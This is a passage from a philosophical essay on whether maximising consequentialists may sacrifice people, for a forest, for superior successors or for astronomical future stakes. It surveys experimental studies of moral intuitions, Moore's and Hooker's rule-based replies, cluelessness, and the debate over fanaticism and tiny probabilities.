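Some maximisers make none of these changes and accept that sacrificing people can be right. They have to explain why so many of us are convinced that it is wrong. Rawls says that utilitarians treat this conviction as "a socially useful illusion". *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian*, an essay by Reducing Suffering, compares a rule like "never murder" to a guard rail against miscalculation. Rawls gives our convictions more weight. He goes back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until they fit together in what he calls reflective equilibrium. On this method, a firm judgement that the cull is wrong counts as evidence against premise (3),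 but we may still have to revise that judgement if the principle has enough support elsewhere.

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People*, studied judgements about killing some individuals to save others. They ran ten studies with 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. In one study, 905 people read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless somebody found a vaccine by infecting ten healthy ones, who would die. The victims and the beneficiaries always belonged to the same species, but some participants read about humans and others about pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), participants rated killing the ten at 2.85 on average for humans and 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many lives saved would justify the killing, 65 per cent of those who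 read about humans said that no number would, compared with 25 to 39 per cent of those who read about animals, depending on the species.

A smaller study asked 142 people to judge sacrifices across species as well. The table shows how many of them thought each killing right.

| | To save 100 humans | To save 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| Kill 10 pigs | 85.9% | 80.3% |

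Only 4.2 per cent approved of killing ten humans for 100 pigs, and 83.8 per cent said that no number of pigs could make it right. This is the closest experimental case to the cull, but it is not very close, because the pigs would benefit. None of the studies tested a gain that was good for nobody. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. About half of these participants approved of killing ten humans to save 100, although most people had thought the same trade clearly wrong in the vaccine story. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter question may have left it unclear whether the ten would have died anyway.

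In a further study with 557 participants, killing or destroying ten to save 100 scored 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects such as chairs and paintings. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a thing could easily be replaced with another of its kind, giving chairs 5.98, pigs 4.46 and humans 1.75, which is close to Regan's complaint about receptacles. More surprisingly, they tended to deny that one human is less valuable than two, with an average agreement of 2.35. Anyone who adds up the value of lives has to accept that one human is less valuable than two, and so does anyone who sends the lifeboat to the five because five lives are worth more than one.

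Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people place some constraint on harming almost anything, and that the constraint weakens as the victim's moral status falls. But what people say about imaginary cases may differ from what they do. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues in which some participants believed they could press a button to divert a painful shock from five mice to one, while others only imagined the choice. Of those who believed the choice was real, 84 per cent pressed the button, but only 66 per cent of those who imagined it said they would.

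Kahane and Caviola doubt that findings like these can settle whether utilitarianism or its rivals are true. A common intuition may have what the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls "presumptive authority", but it loses this if it comes from a discredited source, such as collective self-interest. In a study with 201 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to approve of killing ten puppies to save 100 puppies (3.80) than of killing ten patients in a permanent vegetative state to save 100 such patients (3.10). Suffering doesn't explain this difference, because the story made clear that the patients would never feel anything again. Nor does squeamishness, because participants were more averse to harming the puppies. A preference for our own species might explain it, and many philosophers would discredit that source. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal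 Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, found something similar in three studies with 472 participants. The minds that participants attributed to the victims did not fully explain their aversion to the loss of human lives.

But people protect more than their own species. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, 625 participants thought it worse to kill imaginary aliens with language, beliefs and long-term plans than aliens that acted on instinct. Whether the aliens could suffer made no detectable difference. People may therefore be responding partly to the fact that someone has a life of her own to lead, as Rawls and Nozick thought they should.

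If we are biased towards our own species, that would weaken the case for preferring humans to equally capable successors. It gives much less support to the claim that the authorities may shoot the settlers for the sake of plants, since someone without that bias could still object to killing a creature that has plans and wants to live. Removing the bias might strengthen protections for animals and leave those for the settlers unchanged.

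## Long-run uncertainty as a reason to follow rules

A maximiser who is unmoved by appeals to rights may still have a reason not to kill anyone. According to premise (4), there are, or could be, situations in which sacrificing people produces the most value, but she may never know enough to tell when she is in one. The authorities considering the cull would have to know that the forest won't burn down in thirty years anyway, that the survivors won't take revenge on it, and that the next government won't sell it for timber. Vidal and Delahaye admit that effects on complexity are just as hard to foresee.

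This reply does not show that premise (4) is false. Destroying some settlement might improve the universe over its whole history, even if nobody could ever identify which one. The reply denies only that anyone could have good reason to pick out a particular settlement. It recommends following firm general rules instead of calculating the consequences afresh in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote as early as 1712 that moral rules exist for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

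### Moore's argument for never breaking the rule

Moore is a surprising defender of strict rules, because he fully accepts premise (3). In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he defines our duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. He thinks we should do justice though the heavens fall only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses from the fall of the heavens. From this definition of duty, he argues that nobody should ever break the rule against murder.

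1. To know that an act is our duty, we would have to know all its effects, and those of every alternative, throughout an infinite future. We never know this.
2. We can sometimes tell which of a few alternatives will have better effects in the near future, which means a few centuries at most.
3. The effects of an act fade with time, so the act that is better in the near future is probably better overall.
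4. In the near future, obeying certain rules, including the rule against murder, generally has better effects than breaking them.
5. Nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

Therefore, nobody should ever break these rules.

Moore supports the third step by arguing that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever we did. An act at first changes a small area noticeably, and later changes a wide area only slightly. He does not claim to have proved this, and he admits that without a proof we would have no rational ground for calling any act even probably right.

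For the fourth step, he argues that if murder were common, people would spend much of their time protecting themselves instead of doing something better. He thinks this defence works on almost any view of what is good in itself, because every great good requires a civilised society. Someone who values forests and someone who values happiness could therefore accept the same rule.

In support of the fifth step, Moore says that we know little about the effects of our acts and may also be wrong about how good those effects are. He adds that we are biased, since we usually consider breaking a rule when we would gain something we want by doing so. Even someone who has found a real exception sets a bad example by acting on it. Other people will copy the act in circumstances that don't justify it, and the agent will find it easier to approve of the next breach. Moore concludes that it may be right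 to punish a person for an act that was right in his case but is generally wrong.

The argument works better for ordinary crimes than for the sacrifices at issue here. If the settlers destroy the forest, its species will still be extinct in a hundred years, and if humanity is replaced, it will still be gone. Moore's assumption that effects fade is least plausible for acts and omissions that change the world permanently.

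Moore himself noticed another gap in his argument, which shows that murder is generally harmful only if we assume that most people will go on living. If murder became so common that it ended the human race, nobody could show that this was bad without refuting the pessimist, who thinks human life is on the whole an evil. Moore thought that nobody had conclusively proved or refuted pessimism. His argument therefore counts against killing one settler among many, but not against ending humanity as a whole. Someone who favours replacement need not be a pessimist. She may think that human lives are good but the successors' would be better, and that the successors could maintain whatever civilisation great goods require.

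Moore also recommends strict obedience only to rules that people already generally follow. He doubts that one person does any good by refusing to steal where most people steal. In a country that routinely culled its settlers, his argument would give an official much less reason to refuse to take part.

### Early criticism

Russell's *The Elements of Ethics* (1910) largely follows Moore's book but defines the right act as the one that is wisest on the available evidence, rather than the one that will in fact turn out best. Under Moore's definition, some sacrifices may be right even though nobody could ever detect that they are. Russell's definition rules this out, because a sacrifice that nobody has good reason to make is not right, so our ignorance counts directly against premise (4). But his definition also makes exceptions easier to justify. An official with strong evidence that breaking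 the rule would do more good acts rightly by breaking it, even if the result is a disaster.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes argued against Moore's claim that we need a proof that effects fade. He held that if we cannot tell which of two acts will do more good in the distant future, we may treat the distant effects as equally likely to favour either. The choice then depends on the near effects, however large the distant ones may be.

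Keynes and his friends also rejected Moore's conclusion about rules. In a memoir he read to some of them in 1938, he recalled that as young men they had accepted Moore's account of what is good but discarded his morals, claiming the right to judge every case on its merits. He still called himself an immoralist, but he thought they had failed to see how much civilisation depends on rules and conventions.

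The word "never" in Moore's conclusion is also a problem. Even if 99 out of 100 apparent exceptions are mistakes, the hundredth could do enough good to make up for the others. Moore says in the same chapter that we should weigh how good a result is against how likely we are to achieve it. If so, whether to follow the rule without exception depends on how often people would be wrong to break it and how much is at stake when they are right.

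### How often a careful judge is wrong

Suppose officials consider a million proposals to sacrifice people, and 1 in 10,000 would do more good than harm. Suppose also that a judge is right in 99 per cent of cases, both when the sacrifice is justified and when it isn't.

| | Truly justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 999,900 |
| Proposals she approves | 99 | 9,999 |
| Proposals she rejects | 1 | 989,901 |

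Only 99 of the 10,098 sacrifices she approves, about 1 per cent, are justified. Likewise, most positive results from a good test for a rare disease can be false, because far more healthy people than sick people take the test.

Let G be the gain from each justified sacrifice and L the loss from each mistaken one. If officials always act on her judgement, they make 99 justified sacrifices and 9,999 mistaken ones, so the overall result is 99G − 9,999L. If they follow a rule of never sacrificing anyone, the result is zero. The rule is therefore better unless G is more than 101 times L. A maximiser might claim gains that large when whole galaxies are at stake, but could hardly do so in an ordinary dispute over land.

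The result depends heavily on the two numbers we started with, as the next table shows.

| Proposals that are truly justified | Accuracy of the judge | Approved sacrifices that are justified | G must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.09% | 1,111 × L |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 101 × L |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 50% | L |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | L |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 92% | 0.09 × L |

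The case for the rule is strong only if justified sacrifices are much rarer than the judge's mistakes. Most of us think they are very rare, partly because we value people highly. Someone who ranks any ancient forest above any village will think they are common, and will place herself in the bottom row of the table. The argument is therefore least likely to persuade people like her, whom the rule is most needed to restrain.

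She could also ask for a second opinion. If two judges of this quality make their mistakes independently, and officials act only when both approve, about 98 justified sacrifices and 100 mistaken ones will go ahead. If a third judge must also approve, about 97 justified sacrifices and 1 mistaken one will go ahead. The arithmetic alone therefore supports forbidding officials to act on one person's judgement, but not forbidding them to kill. In practice, though, judges who share a theory and work for the same government tend to make the same mistakes, so the third opinion may add very little to the first.

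Self-interest makes matters worse. Suppose the judges want the settlers' land, and so approve 5 per cent of the unjustified proposals instead of 1 per cent. They then approve 49,995 mistaken sacrifices for every 99 justified ones, and G must be more than 505 times L.

Lost trust does further harm. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, asks what would happen if everyone decided moral questions by calculating consequences, and everyone knew it. We would expect other people to attack or rob us whenever they had persuaded themselves that this would do the most good. We would spend much of our time and money protecting ourselves, and would hardly cooperate with anyone. Suppose each sacrifice, justified or not, does additional harm c by reducing trust. Acting on the judge's approval is then better only if G is greater than 101L + 102c. If c is as large as L, G must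 be greater than 203L.

In the cull, a loss of trust could even harm the forest. Settlers who knew that the authorities killed people to protect rare species would have a reason to destroy any rare plants before an inspector found them. But the risk of losing trust gives the authorities no reason to spare people they could kill secretly. It also gives no reason against replacing humanity, since nobody would be left to lose trust.

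### Cowen's modern version

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with Moore that people are fallible, but not that the effects of their acts fade over time. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he points out that if Hitler's father had come to bed a second later, a different child would have been born and history would have taken another course, so the effects of small acts can grow. Cowen wants political principles that still work when people make errors and deceive themselves, and he defends firm rules and nearly absolute human rights.

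Cowen's main goal is sustainable economic growth, but Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments* quotes him as saying that "Inviolable human rights, where applicable, should constrain the quest for higher economic growth". These rights do not follow from our ignorance of the future, and Cowen says he will not try to derive them from scratch. His discussion of replacement shows why he needs them. If a house would sell for $1 million but costs only $500,000 to rebuild, nobody should spend $800,000 to save it. An economist once asked him why we don't value human lives at replacement cost in the same way. Cowen rejects the idea, partly because a new person would not be the same individual. But he thinks replaceability counts for something, and that losing a civilisation is less tragic if a new and different one takes its place. Without the rights, this reasoning would not rule out killing people to make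 room for a sufficiently impressive successor.

Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019) remarks that most philosophical arguments start from plausible premises and reach surprising conclusions, while Cowen starts from radical premises and ends near the status quo. Arguably, the rights he accepts are much of the reason he ends there.

Cowen discusses the uncertainty itself more fully in an earlier paper, *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He imagines a terrorist about to explode a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping him would change who is born later, and one of those people might be another Hitler. Cowen thinks we should obviously still stop the terrorist, because the immediate loss would be enormous and we have no reason to expect the destruction to produce an equally great good. He adds that even if the far future is impossible to calculate,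 there is some chance that an asteroid will cut it short, and in that case the near effects would determine what we should do.

Cowen concludes that uncertainty should make us pay more attention to very large consequences and less to small ones. In an example he takes from the philosopher James Lenman, the Allies must choose between two beaches on D-Day. They have no idea which landing is more likely to succeed, but they know that one of them would break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. Cowen suggests that some comparisons are too rough for a small difference to settle. If we think Beethoven and Mozart are about equally great, we need not change our minds when someone discovers a two-minute piano piece by Beethoven. But if one landing would kill a hundred civilians, the Allies should choose the other beach.

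This way of thinking could also be dangerous for the settlers. Someone who compares the futures of galaxies may regard a few deaths much as Lenman regards the dog's leg, and Cowen says that incidental costs on the way to a great goal may matter less than we had thought. His further conditions prevent the worst abuses. Policies must take proper account of human rights, so his view does not support Mao's Great Leap Forward. The large consequences he has in mind are also typically ones whose value benevolent observers would not dispute, which includes saving children from smallpox but not filling a galaxy with mathematical strings.

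Cowen also recommends modesty about how to achieve great goals. If your political view has a 2 per cent chance of being right and each of its rivals has a 1.5 per cent chance, yours is the best view available but still almost certainly wrong. It would be reckless to kill anyone because of it.

### Rules for deciding and rules that make acts right

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles from our upbringing without calculating. At the critical level, we choose which principles it would be best for us to have and decide what to do when they conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge, unlimited time and no bias, who could think critically about everything. The rest of us need firm principles because we have none of these advantages. In the worked example, the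 archangel's accuracy is 100 per cent, so he would lose value by following a rule against sacrifice.

For Hare, the rules guide decisions but do not determine which acts are right. If an official refuses to shoot the settlers when shooting them would have had the best outcome, he decided as he should have but, by the maximiser's standard, acted wrongly. In Hooker's everyday example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you truthfully say that you did. She is annoyed, whereas a lie would have gone undetected and done no harm. You followed the best method of making decisions, but consequentialists of this kind must call your answer wrong.

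In Hooker's own theory, rule-consequentialism, rules have both roles. An act is permissible if it is allowed by the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them. Those consequences include the burdens of teaching the rules, so the best rules cannot be too numerous, complicated or demanding. On this theory, the official who refuses to shoot acts rightly even if shooting would have done more good. Hooker therefore rejects premise (3), whereas Hare keeps it and advises maximisers on how to act given that premise.

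Critics accuse rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules. If good consequences are the reason for having rules, it seems odd to obey one when breaking it would have better consequences. Hooker, like Rawls, answers by testing whole theories against our firm moral convictions. If two theories fit about equally well, he prefers the one with fewer assumptions. This will not persuade a maximiser who thinks those convictions are only useful habits.

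Hooker also allows an exception to the ordinary prohibitions when following them would lead to disaster, because a rule that requires people to prevent disasters then overrides them. A holist might consider the destruction of a unique forest a disaster, so this exception could permit the cull. It is less likely to justify sacrificing people in the other two cases, where sparing them means only that the world misses an improvement. Hooker's rules can require people to make significant sacrifices over a lifetime, but no more, so they could hardly oblige anyone to die for better successors.

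### Whether ignorance undermines the rules too

Our ignorance of long-run effects, which has so far counted against killing, may count just as much against the case for the rules. Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that we know almost nothing about which acts have the best consequences. According to the argument as presented in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), many acts affect who will be born, those people affect who is born later, and the effects spread in ways nobody can trace. The foreseeable consequences are only "a drop in the ocean". *The Cluelessness Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who saves the life of one of Hitler's ancestors.

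Cluelessness means being unable to tell which act has the better consequences over the whole future. If the authorities spare the settlers, one of their descendants may become a tyrant or discover a vaccine, but so may somebody born in their place if the authorities kill them. Obeying a rule changes the future as much as breaking it does. Cowen thinks the rule of law makes the future somewhat more predictable, because it limits the harm one madman can do, but he concedes that the long-run consequences of any rule are very hard to calculate. A maximiser who says she knows too little about the consequences to justify killing anyone may therefore have to admit that sparing them is equally hard to justify.

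Hilary Greaves replied to Lenman in 2016 by distinguishing two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, such as deciding whether to help someone cross the road, we have no more reason to think that helping will lead to a catastrophe than that not helping will. The unforeseeable effects cancel out, much as Keynes suggested, so we should help. In complex cases, we have particular reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children's lives, but they may also affect the size of the population, which could be good or bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

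The cull is a complex case. Sparing the settlers may encourage others to clear the next forest, and killing them may create a brutal government that lasts for generations. These possibilities have different causes and different probabilities, so we cannot assume that they cancel out. Keynes thought that on some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*).

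Joanna Burch-Brown offered a different answer to Lenman in 2014. She argued from statistical theory that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we cannot predict the consequences of a particular act, and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns. For example, suppose obeying a rule is better than breaking it by 1 unit on average, while unforeseeable effects typically add or subtract about 1,000 units at random.

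| Independent occasions | Average total advantage of obeying | Typical random variation | Chance that obeying turns out better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 84% |
| 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 98% |

Obeying the rule once is only slightly more likely to do good than harm, but obeying it millions of times is very likely to do good overall, because random effects in opposite directions largely cancel. This calculation depends on the unforeseeable effects being random. If sparing people also had a hidden tendency to make the distant future worse by 2 units each time, repetition would make an overall loss almost certain.

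Even if the effects are random, the same statistics would support any policy that does well in the near future. If killing people in a certain kind of case had foreseeable advantages, a policy of killing them would look better the more often governments applied it. So if the unforeseeable effects cancel out, a maximiser should act on the foreseeable ones, whether they favour sparing people or killing them. If the unforeseeable effects don't cancel out, she has no more reason to obey the rule than to break it. Either way, ignorance of the distant future gives no special support to a ban on killing. The better argument for the ban, which has plenty of historical evidence behind it, is that officials make mistakes about effects they claim to foresee, deceive themselves, and lose people's trust.

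Later work has mostly made cluelessness look harder to escape. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen argued that if our probabilities are as vague as our evidence, even people who care equally about everyone may be permitted to support a charity that grants wishes to sick children over one that prevents malaria. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that we are unaware of many ways our acts could matter, which may leave an impartial altruist without a reason to prefer any option. David Thorstad and Mogensen are more hopeful, arguing that it can be rational for clueless people to use simple decision methods that ignore distant effects. This is close to what Moore and Hare wanted, but we would still have to choose among simple methods, and we can test them only by results we live to see.

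Some defenders of consequentialism reply that none of this makes the theory false. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, adds that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it. Both may be right, but then premises (1) to (3) would survive along with consequentialism, so the settlers would be no safer.

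Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks such problems quickly spread to other moral theories. In "The Paralysis Argument" (2021), William MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of driving to the shops, which slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys and, over the years, will almost certainly cause some deaths that would not otherwise have happened. A strict duty never to cause a death would therefore forbid nearly everything we do. A defender of side constraints can answer that the duty covers only deaths that we intend, or that we can foresee for particular people. An official aiming a rifle at a settler knows whom he is about to kill, so he can tell that the constraint applies without forecasting anything.

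### The best rules for a maximiser of complexity

Moore and Hooker assume that the best rules would be much like the ones we have. This is plausible if human welfare is what matters, but a maximiser of complexity would judge rules by how much organised complexity they preserve and produce. A general ban on killing would probably do quite well by that standard, because people create a great deal of complexity, they create more when they feel safe, and a short rule is easy to teach.

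Another short rule might do better than the ban on killing. "Never destroy the last of anything" is as easy to remember and suits a theory that gives little weight to duplicates, but it would not protect the duplicate community in the near-copy case. A holist who cares most about ecosystems might prefer "never cause an extinction", which would protect the forest but not the settlers.

Caution does not settle which of these rules to adopt. An uncertain planner has a reason to avoid irreversible losses, since she may later learn she was wrong about what matters. But in the cull she must choose between two irreversible losses, because nobody can bring back an extinct species or a dead settler.

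The ban on killing also becomes harder to defend as those who apply it become more capable. The ban has to be simple because children learn slowly and adults forget, and strict because people are biased. Beings with better minds might be able to learn a rule with ten thousand exceptions and apply each correctly. In the replacement case, the successors could be closer to Hare's archangel than we are, and then our limitations would give them no reason to spare us.

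### Whether ignorance is the right reason

Suppose a settler asks the official why he did not shoot her, and he replies that he could not be sure it would do more good than harm. She would be relieved but not very reassured, because his answer implies that better information could change his mind. She would therefore have reason to fear every improvement in ecological forecasting. If he had instead said that she is not his to use, better forecasts would not affect his decision.

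Most of us are much more confident that shooting her would be wrong than about the distant effects of her death, or about what would happen if everyone accepted a given rule. If the wrongness of killing her depended on those effects, our confidence would be unjustified. A maximiser can reply that it is unjustified, and that our conviction is only a useful illusion. But to say that killing her would be wrong, the maximiser still needs evidence that her death would make the world worse, and a useful illusion does not provide it.

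Hare has a better reply to the settler. He would say that a well-brought-up official does not think about probabilities when told to shoot an innocent person. The official finds the idea unthinkable, and critical thinking justifies that reaction. Such an official would be a much safer neighbour than one who calculated. But suppose the official reads Hare and learns that he finds killing unthinkable only because people like him usually misjudge the exceptions. When he next meets a case that looks like a real exception, and three independent experts agree with him, he must decide whether to keep trusting the feeling. If he is a maximiser, he cannot answer that the settler has a right to live whatever the experts say.

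## Enormous stakes and small probabilities

The case for a strict rule against sacrifice depends on how much is at stake. In the example of the judge who is right 99 per cent of the time, the rule does better unless each justified sacrifice gains more than 101 times what each mistaken one loses. Some estimates of what humanity could gain by settling space are so large that a factor of 101 hardly matters.

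### How much space could hold

Baum expects that collecting all the Sun's radiation would provide a billion times the energy available on Earth. Doing the same at a billion stars would multiply this by another billion. Stars will also shine for about 10<sup>14</sup> more years, while the Earth will stay habitable for only a few billion, which adds a factor of about 10<sup>5</sup>. Together, these factors bring his estimate to 10<sup>23</sup> times the energy available on Earth.

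This estimate is of energy, so it measures value only if people elsewhere could turn energy into good lives about as well as we do. Baum also admits that nobody knows whether such a civilisation is possible or what it would cost. If it cost 10<sup>23</sup> times as much as reducing poverty, it might not be worthwhile. But he thinks we cannot rule out an infinite opportunity on physical grounds.

The astronomer Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, estimates what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumes that no other technological civilisation lives in the Local Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that our descendants will eventually use all its stars. He also assumes that settlement would follow the same course whenever it began. Each century of delay then wastes a century of light from about 10<sup>12</sup>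 suns. If a tenth of that energy powered computers running at nearly the temperature of empty space, they could process about 5 × 10<sup>69</sup> bits. Ćirković divides this by 10<sup>23</sup> bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, and concludes that humanity loses 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> human lifetimes for each century of delay.

The last step looks wrong because the division seems to count seconds of experience rather than lifetimes. Dyson derived his figure from the energy a person uses in about one second of consciousness. A life of eighty years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, which would reduce the loss to about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> lifetimes, close to the 10<sup>38</sup> that Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003. Ćirković calls such estimates notoriously speculative, and the figure would shrink in proportion if humanity could reach only part of the supercluster.

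### A one-in-a-trillion chance

We find the expected value of an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The table below does this for a one-in-a-trillion chance of three different gains and compares each result with the deaths of all eight billion people now alive. The last row uses Bostrom's suggestion that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which amounts to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

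| Possible gain | Lives gained on average | Compared with eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> lives (Ćirković) | 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> times as many |
| 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> lives (corrected) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as many |
| 10<sup>16</sup> lives (Earth only) | 10,000 | About a millionth as many |

In the first two rows, a maximiser who counts possible lives equally with actual ones would kill everyone alive for this chance if she had no better option. Ćirković's possible mistake would not change her decision. But at these odds the Earth's future alone would not justify the killing, so the conclusion depends on the value of a future in space.

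Astronomical stakes may not defeat the case for rules. They make G, the gain from a justified sacrifice, enormous, but they may also make L, the loss from a mistaken one, just as large. If killing people can make a galactic civilisation more likely, it can also make one less likely, for example by starting a war that destroys us. When G and L are equally large, G is not 101 times L, so the rule is better.

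Haste is especially hard to justify. A century is a trillionth of 10<sup>14</sup> years. If the stars' output stayed steady, a massacre that brought settlement forward by a century would do more harm than good if it also raised the risk of extinction by more than about one in a trillion. Baum reaches a similar practical conclusion. He thinks people should eventually colonise space on an immense scale, but should for now give priority to preventing catastrophes that could end civilisation, because they can settle space later only if civilisation survives.

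These replies will persuade a maximiser only while she thinks that killing would on balance make the great future less likely, or has no idea whether it would raise or lower the chance. If she becomes convinced that a particular massacre would on balance raise the chance of that future by one in a trillion, her theory implies that she should carry it out.

### Why anyone would accept fanaticism

Many people would reject her theory at this point because it is fanatical. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that that chance of V is better than a certainty of v.

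Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. You could spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one person from dying of malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that donating to the research would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, and even if the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this result conflicts with his own intuition, but he thinks we should accept it.

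He gives little weight to the intuition because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If we treat 1 per cent as zero, our reaction to one in a trillion may be unreliable. However, this explains only why we might undervalue a remote chance, and someone who objects to killing a billion people for that chance may be responding to the killing.

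Wilkinson also has arguments that do not assume we should maximise expected value. The simplest is a series of trades, which Beckstead and Thomas turn into a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and makes success only 0.1 per cent less likely, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living another day is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

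Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three strange implications in such cases. If the theory is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, the whole series is acceptable. If it is timid, then at some point no increase in the prize, however great, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Otherwise, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

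Timidity has surprising consequences, though it may seem the obvious choice. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to change the prize so that it saves 10,000, except that in one win out of a hundred the equipment partly fails and saves only 999. This seems a great improvement. They then offer more changes, each saving ten times as many people when all goes well and one fewer when the equipment fails. After 1,000 changes, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people, and you save nobody if the equipment fails. A timid theory sometimes implies that the final raffle is no better than the first, and therefore that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

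Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose Ann thinks that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving people, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. She might still give up saving one person for certain if the same chance could save enough people. In that case, multiplying the number of people in both options by 1,000 changes her preference, even though their proportion stays the same. Alternatively, she might refuse to give up even the smallest certain benefit for such a chance. Then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. She might have to say that a 50 per cent chance of saving a billion people is no better than a 50.0001 per cent chance of curing a headache.

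Wilkinson's last arguments concern the distant past. Suppose we value the total welfare in all of history, and are uncertain how much there was in ancient Egypt. If this uncertainty has the right shape, adding it to a safe option and a risky one can make the risky option at least as likely as the safe one to reach every possible total, and more likely to reach some. The risky option is then clearly better, even for someone who would reject it if she knew what Egypt had been like. So someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her choice depend on her uncertainty about ancient Egypt, even though she can't affect what happened there. In Wilkinson's similar case about the ancient Indus Valley, someone might have to choose the risky option today while knowing that, whatever further research revealed, she would then no longer think it better.

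These arguments have not settled the matter. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) points out that the general principles behind the arguments about distant places and the Indus Valley are themselves inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of them support it. He finds all the consistent views very strange. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reject fanaticism by allowing our attitude to risk to depend on how much is at stake. They accept one side of the dilemma about scale and deny that it is absurd. That seems reasonable, since many people would take a gamble with a few lives that they would refuse with a few billion.

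In "Against Anti-Fanaticism" (2025), Christian Tarsney argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles, but that the positive case for fanaticism needs more contentious ones. He favours a middle position, on which we may have preferences that are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism in every case. This would remove the duty to sacrifice people for a remote chance of an enormous gain, but not necessarily the permission, so whether people were sacrificed could still depend on the preferences of whoever was in charge.

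All of these arguments are about which uncertain prospect is better. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that we ought always to choose the best one. The danger comes from combining fanaticism about value with maximising, so someone could accept fanaticism, reject premise (3), and refuse to kill anyone.

### The charge of atrocity

Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, fear that it could provide this combination. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that an unidentified madman somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström worries that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

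This case holds even if humanity never spreads through the galaxy. If the Earth alone could support another 10<sup>16</sup> lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would save 10<sup>10</sup> lives on average, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. We take one-in-a-million risks seriously when we design aircraft, so the case doesn't depend on an especially tiny probability either.

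The president has better options, such as calling the German police. A nuclear attack would also probably raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, so a competent maximiser would not order it. But if the president could kill the Germans without any risk to the rest of the world, and had no other way to stop the madman, the calculation would favour doing so.

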